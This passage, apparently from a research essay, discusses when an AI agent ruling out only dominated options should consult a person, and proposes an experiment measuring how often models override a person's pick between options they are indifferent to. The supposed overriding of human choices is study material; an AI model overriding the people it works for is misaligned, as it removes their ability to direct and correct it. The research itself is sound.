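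An agent that follows dominance alone couldn't practically ask a person about every open choice. For random prospects with a hundred payoff levels, dominance ranks only one pair in 50, so the agent would ask about the other 49. It would do better to ask only when reasonable attitudes to risk favor different options, which requires the designer to say which attitudes are reasonable. Such an agent would choose the thousand without asking, but might ask whether to give up ten certain survivors for a small chance of saving many more.

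An experiment could test the two views against each other. Researchers would first find pairs of options between which a model has a real gap, by testing small improvements to the options, varying the labels and letting the model decline to choose. A person would then pick one option from each pair, and the model could accept a small penalty to get the other. If models overrode the person less often on these pairs than on pairs they rank, and this difference persisted after further training and over long tasks, gaps would be leaving room for human instructions to settle the choice. If the person gave no instruction and the model's picks changed with the wording, model version or random seed, without any request for guidance, that would support the worry about missing specification. The same model could produce both results, since an agent may accept every correction and still choose badly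 when unsupervised.
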